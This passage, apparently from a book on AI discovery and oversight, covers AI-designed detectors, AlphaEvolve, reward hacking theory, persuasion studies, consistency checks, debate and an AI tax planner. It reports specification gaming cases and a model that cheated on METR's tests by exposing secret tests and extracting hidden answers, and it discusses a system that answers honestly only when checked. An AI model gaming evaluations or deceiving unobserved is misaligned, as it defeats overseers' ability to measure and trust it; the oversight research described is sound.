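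Adhikari recalled that the first detector designs "were really not comprehensible by people" and that he would have called them ridiculous if a student had brought them to him. His team took months to understand one of them, even after simplifying it. That design sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. This probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. The design was therefore new, but people already had the concepts needed to understand it.

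Most of the designs that Krenn and colleagues examined also have an unusual arrangement of two lasers that shine into the arms from the sides, whereas LIGO splits the beam of a single laser. The all-purpose design needs only two 36-watt lasers, compared with one 152-watt laser in Voyager. It turned out to resemble an arrangement that Ronald Drever, one of LIGO's founders, had proposed much earlier.

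Making a design easier to understand sometimes made it less sensitive. The researchers accepted half the original sensitivity to get a version of the neutron-star design that people could follow. A physicist who wants to learn from the design may prefer the simplified version, but an astronomer who only wants to observe neutron-star mergers may not. idw, a German science news service, quotes Krenn as saying that machines can now discover "super-human solutions" in science and that the task of humans is to understand them.

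### One multiplication fewer

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over computer programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that it keeps a collection of candidate programs and uses language models to propose changes to them. It then runs and scores the changed programs and feeds the best ones into the next round. Random changes nearly always break a program, so a language model trained on a great deal of code is a much better source of changes than chance.

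Its best-known result concerns matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To multiply two of them, one multiplies the entries of a row by those of a column and adds up the products, and repeats this for each row and column. For tables of 2 by 2 this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, at the cost of more additions. Four of his seven products are

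$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}), & m_2 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11}),\\
m_3 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}, & m_4 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}).
\end{aligned}$$

If we expand $m_1 + m_2 - m_3 + m_4$, everything cancels except $a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$, which is the correct top-left entry. The other three entries work similarly. Few people would come up with these combinations, but anyone who knows school algebra can check them.

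A 4 by 4 table can be treated as a 2 by 2 table whose entries are 2 by 2 tables, so multiplying two of them by using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), that remained the record for general number systems until AlphaEvolve found a method with 48. The saving grows when the method is nested. Multiplying 4,096 by 4,096 tables takes six levels of nesting, which reduces the count from 49⁶, or about 13.8 billion, to 48⁶, or about 12.2 billion.

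Whether 48 is a record depends on which methods are included. In 1970 Abraham Waksman showed how to multiply 4 by 4 tables of ordinary numbers with 46 multiplications. His method relies on $x \times y$ being equal to $y \times x$, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it can't be nested. It is better for multiplying one pair of small tables with as few multiplications as possible, while AlphaEvolve's is better as a building block for large ones. Neither count measures speed, because a computer also spends time on additions and moving data.

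AlphaEvolve's method is as certain to be correct as Strassen's, though confirming it takes a longer expansion. People have since improved on it. The method used complex numbers, which turned out to be unnecessary, as *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives one without them. The paper also takes another AlphaEvolve result, for multiplying a 3 by 4 matrix by a 4 by 7 matrix, and uses its symmetries to rewrite it with ordinary fractions.

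AlphaEvolve can find a solution without finding the idea behind it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem in which researchers asked it for a construction that worked for every whole number $n$, but scored its programs only on perfect squares such as 4, 9 and 16. It found the best possible solution for all perfect squares. Some of its programs produced this solution directly, while others reached it without identifying the mathematical principle that made it work. One of the latter was only sometimes optimal for other values of $n$.

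### High scores nobody wanted

In that experiment, the gap between the instructions and the score was harmless because the researchers knew about it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and colleagues, collects dozens of stories from people who discovered such a gap only when they saw the results.

In one case, researchers gave program-repair software a faulty program for sorting lists and a test that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed the test because it had no numbers out of order.

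Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, wanted simulated creatures that could walk or crawl, so he scored them by their average speed over a short trial. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which kept them moving quickly throughout the trial. He eliminated these by letting each creature settle on the ground before he started measuring.

In a student competition, programs played noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, with five in a row to win. One program won many games by placing a mark very far away. Its opponents tried to represent a board large enough to include the mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss.

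Perhaps the most famous example is in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published at OpenAI in December 2016. It describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, and it never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. Much of the fear of superintelligence is that a system pursuing a badly stated goal would do the same on a much larger scale.

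No one had conceived of any of these solutions, and they score better than what people had in mind on the measure the search was maximising. The same process of variation and selection produced ST5's antenna. Successful projects also run into such results along the way. When Krenn and colleagues scored their detectors at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search produced designs that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and nowhere else. Thompson had to adjust his scoring because circuits that merely copied their input would otherwise have earned a few points, and the search would have settled on them.

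Researchers who find a trick like this usually change the score and run the search again, which works as long as somebody notices the trick. A boat going round in circles on fire is easy to notice, but a detector that overheats only in conditions nobody simulated might look like a success until someone built it.

### How rarely a proxy is safe

We would like to know which proxies are safe to maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if increasing its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true goal, meaning what people really want. The paper proves that this condition is very demanding. If a system may use any policy, including randomised ones, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy just as the true goal does, or if one of the two is constant. The constant cases don't help, because a search can't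 improve a constant proxy, and every policy is equally good under a constant goal.

A proxy can fail even if it puts all the outcomes in the right order. Suppose a courier firm cares about three outcomes and uses a customer rating as its proxy:

| Outcome | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel lost | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives today | 5 | 1 |
| Arrives within the hour | 6 | 6 |

A careful driver who always delivers on the day earns a true value of 5 and a rating of 1. A reckless driver who loses half the parcels and delivers the rest within the hour averages 3 on both. Replacing the careful driver with the reckless one therefore raises the firm's rating but lowers the true value. The rating is a proxy that exaggerates the benefit of very fast delivery, so a policy with some randomness can get a higher rating while producing less true value.

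If the firm could choose only between the three certain outcomes, the proxy would be safe. Skalse and colleagues show that every finite set of policies has some proxies that are safe and nontrivial. Under the theorem, nearly every proxy allows a harmful policy when the choice of policies is wide enough, but the theorem can't be used to predict how often a search will find such a policy or how much harm it will do.

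*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what engineers worry about. It starts from a base policy, such as the way people typically drive, under which the proxy and the true goal tend to rise and fall together. A policy optimised for the proxy counts as reward hacking if it does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. The courier firm's new driver would count as reward hacking if the firm's drivers had previously averaged 5, but not if they had averaged 2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from 2022. Most engineers will only have imperfect proxies, and this definition allows for an imperfect proxy that is still worth using.

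### Measuring a model that cheats

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, ran into the same difficulty when it tried to measure one model's capability. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR calculates this by giving the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people anything from a few minutes to a day, and recording how reliably it completes them. The length is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. If a model completed most of the tasks that take people ten minutes, half of those that take two hours and few of those that take a day, its horizon would be two hours.

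In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means improving the score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests it would face. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR obtained three estimates of the time horizon from the same runs:

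- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The last is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions can affect how much a model cheats.

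These numbers differ partly because there are different standards for counting cheating. A firm that wants working software would count a stolen answer as a failure, while a bank testing whether a model could break into its systems might count it as a success. Even under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, 11.3 hours may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Discarding those runs avoids this problem but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones. OpenAI had the right to review the report, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

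### Three designs and the weights between them

Once people notice that a program is returning empty lists, they all agree that this isn't what they wanted. Designs that work as intended but have different strengths are harder to judge. Suppose a search finds three detectors and engineers score each from 0 to 100, with a higher cost score meaning a cheaper detector.

| Design | Sensitivity | Cost | Reliability |
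|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 80 |

B dominates C because it is more sensitive, cheaper and equally reliable. Anyone who cares only about these three qualities can reject C without deciding how much each one matters.

This doesn't work for A and B, because A is more sensitive but B is cheaper and more reliable. A common way to decide is to give each quality a weight, with weights that add up to 1, and to compare the weighted totals:

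$$\text{total} = w_s \times \text{sensitivity} + w_c \times \text{cost} + w_r \times \text{reliability}.$$

A is 30 points ahead on sensitivity and 30 points behind on each of the others, so its total exceeds B's by

$$30w_s - 30w_c - 30w_r = 30(2w_s - 1).$$

A therefore wins if sensitivity has more than half the weight, and B wins if it has less. With equal weights, A scores 60 and B scores 70. An astronomer who gives sensitivity a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each gets 72 for A and 66 for B. An accountant can agree with the astronomer on every number in the table and still prefer B.

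The ranking under equal weights depends on how the engineers turned measurements into scores, so equal weights don't avoid taking sides. Suppose the sensitivity score is proportional to a detector's range. Someone might reasonably care instead about how many events it will record, which grows with the cube of the range. A's range is 1.5 times B's, so A records about 3.4 times as many events. If A keeps its score of 90, B's falls from 60 to about 27. With equal weights, A still gets 60, but B now gets 59 and falls behind A. C remains behind B on any such scale.

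Engineers often use minimum requirements instead of weights, as NASA did for its antennas. If the detector must score at least 60 for reliability, A fails. But someone has to choose that minimum, and A would pass if it were 50. Krenn and colleagues made the same sort of choice when they set the penalties for laser power in their objective function. A weaker penalty would have allowed designs with more risk of damage in return for sensitivity.

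A machine can make the choice easier by discarding every dominated design and leaving people to choose among the rest, with a clear view of how much reliability they would give up for a little more sensitivity. It may also find a design D that scores 95, 75 and 85, which would dominate A, B and C. The astronomer and the accountant could then both call D better without agreeing on weights, though they would still be assuming that the table includes everything they care about. If D depended on a laser that only one company in the world could repair, someone who had to keep the detector running for thirty years might still prefer B.

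## Judging answers that no human can check

People can compare detectors by measuring their sensitivity, but some questions offer nothing to measure. Suppose a government asks a machine whether to join a defence alliance, and the machine answers that joining would cut the chance of a major war in the next forty years from 12% to 5%. Nobody can prove this, and waiting forty years wouldn't settle it, because even a war would not refute a forecast of 5%. If the machine forecasts better than human experts, their disagreement is weak evidence that it is wrong. People may therefore be unable to tell whether an answer is correct, let alone how good it is.

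### Why approval is weak evidence

If the government asked the machine to explain its forecast, the explanation could convince the ministers even if the forecast were wrong. AI systems are now very good at convincing people, and how convincing they are has little to do with whether they are right. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted about something non-political.

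The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions a further 4.6 points. After about eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters who returned still moved opinions 4.1 points less than the AI did.

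The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. The more claims a persuader made, the further opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell the difference, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

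In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control chat, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were chatting with strangers in a paid survey, while ministers would have advisers and more time. Still, a government that signs a treaty while it is convinced can't easily withdraw when the effect fades.

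People have some protection against false claims when they are already confident of the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI models defended falsehoods as persuasively as truths when people were unsure, but did relatively worse with falsehoods when people were confident of the truth. Confidence was a poor guide to whether people were right, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People have little reason to be confident beforehand about a question that nobody can check, so they probably have less protection there.

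### Checking answers against each other

People who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers can't both be right. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.6 to an event and, when asked separately, 0.3 to the event not happening. The two probabilities should add up to 1, so we know at least one is wrong, even if we know nothing about the event. But we can't tell from the contradiction alone which figure to correct. The 0.3 might need to be 0.4, or the 0.6 might need to be 0.7, or both could be far off, if the right figures are 0.1 and 0.9.

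Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. They look for questions $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that stand in some relation $P$ which people can verify, and which forces the correct answers into another relation $Q$. A system $f$ is consistent if its own answers always obey the same rule:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

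In the example, $P$ is "the second question is the negation of the first" and $Q$ is "the answers add up to 1". One violation proves that the system is wrong somewhere, but passing any number of checks doesn't prove that it is right.

They began with Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its rating shouldn't change much in any of these cases:

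- someone rotates or reflects a board without pawns, where direction doesn't matter;
- the two players swap positions and colours;
- a player makes the only legal move;
- a player makes the move that Leela itself recommends.

Leela was usually consistent, but rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.5 in about 180 of 200,000 positions without pawns (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had made the move, which allowed White to force checkmate, Leela put the chance at 0%. Letting Leela search eight times as many positions made such failures only about three to seven times rarer. A method designed to find failures turned up as many as nine times more than random sampling did.

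The language models of the time did much worse at forecasting. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, but GPT-4's total was off by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of pairs. It also sometimes predicted that sporting records would get worse over time, which is impossible. It did worst on Bayes' rule, which gives two ways to calculate the probability that events A and B both happen. If a system gives B a probability of 0.4, and A a probability of 0.6 if B happens, the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If it also gives A a probability of 0.5, and B a probability of 0.3 if A happens, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The two results should match, but GPT-4's differed by a large amount in 58.8% of cases. When the researchers prompted it to consider each question together with its opposite, large errors on negated pairs fell to 2.9%, but errors on reworded questions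 and Bayes' rule became more common.

In a legal test, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Lawyers may disagree about whether a particular suspect should get bail, but they can agree that an extra crime shouldn't improve the suspect's chances.

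Developers have long since replaced these language models, so the failure rates are history. The method also works on newer systems, and Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended it to ten relations between probabilities:

| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | the same event in other words has the same probability |
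| Consequence | if A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum |
| And with or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) |
| Two conditionals | P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
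| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) |

The last of these would be useful to the government. If the chance of war is 5% with the alliance and 12% without it, the overall chance must lie between 5% and 12%, however likely the country is to join. If the machine's estimate of the overall chance elsewhere is 20%, its estimates are inconsistent.

Paleka and colleagues measure a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the system. Suppose the system sold tickets that pay a dollar, at prices equal to its probabilities. A trader could buy one ticket on the event for 60 cents and one against it for 30, and would be certain to collect a dollar for 90 cents. The researchers' own measure assumes a market in which prices move as people trade. For an event with probability $p$ and its negation with probability $q$, it is

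$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, this gives about 0.011, just above the 0.01 threshold for failing the check. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks.

The researchers then compared consistency with accuracy on questions whose outcomes were already known. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. The check on conditional probabilities was among the best predictors of accuracy, while the negation check was useless on one of the two sets of questions. These results give some reason to prefer a consistent forecaster when nobody knows the outcomes, though the correlation is partly due to better models being both more consistent and more accurate.

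Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. The researchers built a program that adjusts contradictory forecasts until they fit together. If a forecaster gave a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.3 that it won't, the program would change these to about 0.65 and 0.35. If the event's true probability is 0.7, the new forecast is better, but if it is 0.1, the new forecast is worse. In tests, the adjusted forecasts became more consistent on the relations the program had used, but not reliably more accurate.

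A perfectly consistent system can therefore still be wrong. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. A system can also be consistent in pursuing ends that people reject. A program that refuses bail to everyone never treats a defendant better for having a worse criminal record, and an adviser can rank every treaty by how many weapons it will sell without contradicting itself.

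Strategic advice is also hard to judge because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a warning of war leads the government to rearm, the chance of war changes. Fluri and colleagues point out that several different forecasts may then each be accurate if people believe them. Their checks don't allow for this.

### Training a strong model on weak judgments

Instead of judging each answer, people could train a system on their own imperfect judgments and hope that it learns what they were trying to judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a weak language model in place of the people. They trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers.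 Their measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model 90% and the student 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the two models, or half.

The strong model already knew a great deal from its earlier training, so its teacher's labels may only have had to show it which task to do. That would explain how it could outperform its only teacher. Similarly, someone fluent in French could work out what a grammar test was testing even if it was badly marked.

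On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers and sometimes over 40% from teachers close to their own level. Results were worst for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, with students usually recovering only about 10%. This is worrying because, of these tasks, predicting preferences is the closest to judging worth.

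Students also copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, a student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with theoretical results, which suggest that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors. The results also suggest that the teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

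These experiments show that a system can do better than the judgments it learned from, but they don't give people a way to tell when it has. Burns and colleagues could calculate the share recovered only because they had the correct answers. A student model has to answer differently from its teacher to improve on it, and without the correct answers nobody can tell which of the different answers are better. The researchers add that human errors may be easier for a superhuman model to imitate than a small model's errors were for their students. Their students had also learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, while nobody has written down superhuman answers for a future model to learn from.

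### Debate before a weaker judge

A person who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge a debate about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two equally capable systems argue over a question and that a human then decides which one made the most true and useful statements. Each system tries to win, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

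They illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, so the debate goes like this:

1. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. She might say 41,538 below 500,000, which is true, and 36,962 above, which is two too many.
2. Her opponent, Bob, points to the half where her number is wrong.
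3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and Bob again picks the part with a false number.
4. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The judge only has to add numbers and make one easy check. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false number to point out.

In theory, debates like this can settle questions far beyond what the judge could work out. But the original theory assumed that the honest side could take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs far fewer steps, even against a dishonest opponent that can take exponentially many.

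In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), language models that had read a science-fiction story debated the answer to a question about it, and judges who had not read the story had to answer the question. Human judges got 60% right with no help, 78% after questioning a single adviser who argued for one answer, and 88% after a debate. Models acting as judges got 48%, 54% and 76%. Model judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This suggests that persuasive ability is less likely to mislead a judge when an opponent can respond.

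The experiment favoured debate in an important way, because a program marked which quotations really came from the story. Khan and colleagues say that without this check, a debater could have invented a story in which the wrong answer was right. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text.

More recent experiments have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A single adviser made no significant difference. Groups of judges using weighted votes reached 65.3%. When models acted as judges, debate sometimes improved their accuracy and sometimes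 reduced it.

What the judge does with the arguments seems to matter a great deal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic problems that a program could check. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's claims. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Debate may not be the best format for a very weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that a format in which two advisers worked through their disagreement together beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones.

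Debate can expose a bad argument, but it can't supply missing evidence. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. A forecast of war in forty years has partly the same problem. One system could catch the other misquoting a treaty or miscalculating a probability, and the ministers could check those points. But if the dispute depends on how a foreign leader who is now a child will behave, the ministers have no evidence to check, and the more persuasive system may win.

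### The argument from track record

Perhaps people don't need to check every answer. They trust a doctor's advice partly because earlier advice from the same doctor turned out well. The corresponding argument for a machine is roughly this:

1. The machine has been right about a great many questions that people could check.
2. The abilities that made it right about those also apply to questions that people can't check.
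3. So it is probably right about those too.

A long record of correct answers can be strong evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose a system has answered 1,000 questions without a mistake. If its error rate were 0.3%, it would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). Its error rate is therefore probably below 0.3%, but only for questions like the ones it has answered.

The objection to judging a system by its record on checkable questions is that uncheckable ones may differ in the ways that matter. Burden (2024) argues in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that every evaluation is implicitly a prediction about how a system will behave outside it, and that this prediction can fail when conditions change. The Go program KataGo, for example, had an excellent record against people until some of them learned the ring trick. The number of tests needed also grows very quickly with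 the number of ways in which cases can differ. If questions vary in six respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are a million combinations.

More tests can reduce this worry, but they can't rule out that a system gives its best answer only when it expects that people can check, and otherwise says whatever serves its own ends. Such a system would have the same perfect record on checkable questions as one that always gives its best answer, so the record, however long, gives no reason to think that a system is one kind rather than the other.

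People can make this harder to exploit by asking questions that only look uncheckable, because they secretly know the answer or can find it out later at great expense. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues published a set of questions whose outcomes nobody will know until 2028, which gives forecasters a few years without feedback. If a system can't tell which of its answers people will eventually check, it has a reason to answer all of them well. But checking a forty-year forecast this way would take forty years, and a capable system might guess which questions are tests.

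Even a system that forecasts honestly and well may give bad advice. It could correctly predict that joining an alliance would reduce the chance of war, but recommend joining because its goal is to increase arms sales. A record of accurate forecasts is much stronger evidence of what a system knows than of what its goals are.

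## Tax and redistribution rules designed by AI

Almost any change to a tax leaves some people richer and others poorer, so even an AI that always forecast correctly, and whose motives nobody doubted, could not find the best income tax until someone told it what "best" meant. Since about 2020, researchers have trained AI systems to set taxes and share out money. These systems have outperformed well-known alternatives, but by standards the researchers chose.

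### Three people and four policies

Suppose a country has three inhabitants, and a machine has worked out exactly what each would receive under policies A, B and C.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 90 | 120 | 10 | 18,000 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 35 | 90 | 25 | 26,250 |
| C | 20 | 35 | 50 | 105 | 20 | 35,000 |

A welfare function is a rule for combining the situations of everyone affected into a single ranking of outcomes. The last three columns correspond to three simple welfare functions, and a different policy ranks first under each.

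- The sum favours A. By this standard it makes no difference who gets the money.
- The smallest income favours B, because its poorest person gets 25. What the others get doesn't matter.
- The product favours C. Doubling anyone's income doubles the product, so an extra 10 for someone who has 10 counts as much as an extra 90 for someone who has 90.

Part of this disagreement may be about facts. If people's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their income, so that each doubling of income adds the same amount, then C produces the most total wellbeing, and someone who wanted to maximise that total would choose C over A. But someone who cares most about the worst off would still choose B, and no further information about incomes would change that.

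Suppose the machine finds a policy D that nobody had thought of, under which the three receive 22, 36 and 52. D dominates C because everybody gets more, so people who favoured C should switch. D also has the largest product, 41,184. But its sum is 110, less than A's 120, and its smallest income is 22, less than B's 25. People who judge by the sum or the smallest income therefore have no reason to switch.

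As with the detectors, finding a better policy could have ended the argument. A policy that gave the three people 26, 37 and 91 would dominate A, B, C and D. But the economy may not allow such a policy, in which case the machine could not find one.

### The AI Economist

Governments can't experiment freely with taxes, and past data are a poor guide to a new tax because people change what they do in response. For *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues therefore built a small simulated economy. They trained simulated workers to earn money and a simulated government, which they call the planner, to tax them.

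The world is a grid with four or ten workers. They gather wood and stone, trade them for coins, and use one unit of each to build a house, which earns the builder 10 to 30 coins depending on skill. Every action takes effort, and building takes ten times as much as gathering. A simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of 5% from 0 to 100%, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and divides the money equally among the workers. It receives data on their earnings and trades, but not on their skill.

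The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error. A worker's reward rises with its coins and falls with its effort, while the planner's reward is a measure of social welfare. Training is unstable because the workers' best behaviour changes whenever the planner changes the taxes, and vice versa. The researchers therefore let the workers practise for 50 million steps without taxes. The planner then set nearly random rates for a while, so that the workers learned to cope with many tax schedules before the planner began to improve its own.

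The planner's main rival was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It gives the best marginal rate at each income, meaning the share of the next coin earned that goes in tax:

$$\tau = \frac{1 - G}{1 - G + a\,e}.$$

Here $G$ is the average weight the government gives to people who earn more than this, compared with an average weight of 1 for everyone. The number $a$ describes how incomes are spread around that level. The elasticity $e$ is roughly the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%. If $G$ is 0.4, $a$ is 2 and $e$ is 0.87, the rate is 0.6 / 2.34, or about 26%. A government that gave no weight to richer people would set $G$ to 0 and tax at 36%. If $G$ were still 0.4 but people responded more strongly to taxes, with an $e$ of 3, the rate would be 9%. The formula separates a value judgement, $G$, from facts about the economy, $a$ and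 $e$.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the planner in a simpler economy that satisfies the Saez formula's assumptions, where it learned almost the same tax as the formula. They then compared the two in the full simulation. In the revised study, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), the planner's objective was either equality times productivity or an average of the workers' wellbeing, weighted towards the poor. With four workers, it improved on the Saez formula by more than 12% on the first objective and more than 8% on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The planner also beat a free market without taxes and a simplified version of the US federal income tax, although its lead over the US tax was not statistically significant in one of the six settings.

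The comparison with the Saez formula was reasonably fair. A standard estimate from the simulated data put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the researchers tried many values and used the one that worked best for the formula, about 3. The gap is largely due to the formula's assumption that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anybody else. In the simulation, when the rate in the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The prices of both fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, even though the higher rate didn't apply to them.

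In the setting with four workers, the planner's schedule had its highest rates on incomes from 39 to 160 coins and its lowest rates just below and just above that range. Under the other taxes, rates only rose or only fell with income. Zheng and colleagues say they can't give an intuitive explanation of the schedules the planner learned, though repeated training in the same setting led to similar ones.

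Workers learned to exploit the schedules by concentrating their income in some years. Suppose the rate is 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on all other income. A worker who earns 120 coins each year pays 44 a year, or 88 over two years. One who earns 240 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 72. Concentrating income never saves money if the rates rise steadily with income, and the researchers didn't observe it under the US schedule. The planner still achieved the highest welfare.

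### What the planner's score counts

In a 2021 version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues give the exact definition of equality times productivity. Productivity is the sum of everyone's coins. Equality is 1 when everybody has the same and 0 when one worker has everything. For three people, it is 1 minus the gap between the richest and the poorest, divided by the sum. If $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the incomes from lowest to highest, then

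$$\left(1 - \frac{x_3 - x_1}{x_1 + x_2 + x_3}\right)(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) = 2x_1 + x_2.$$

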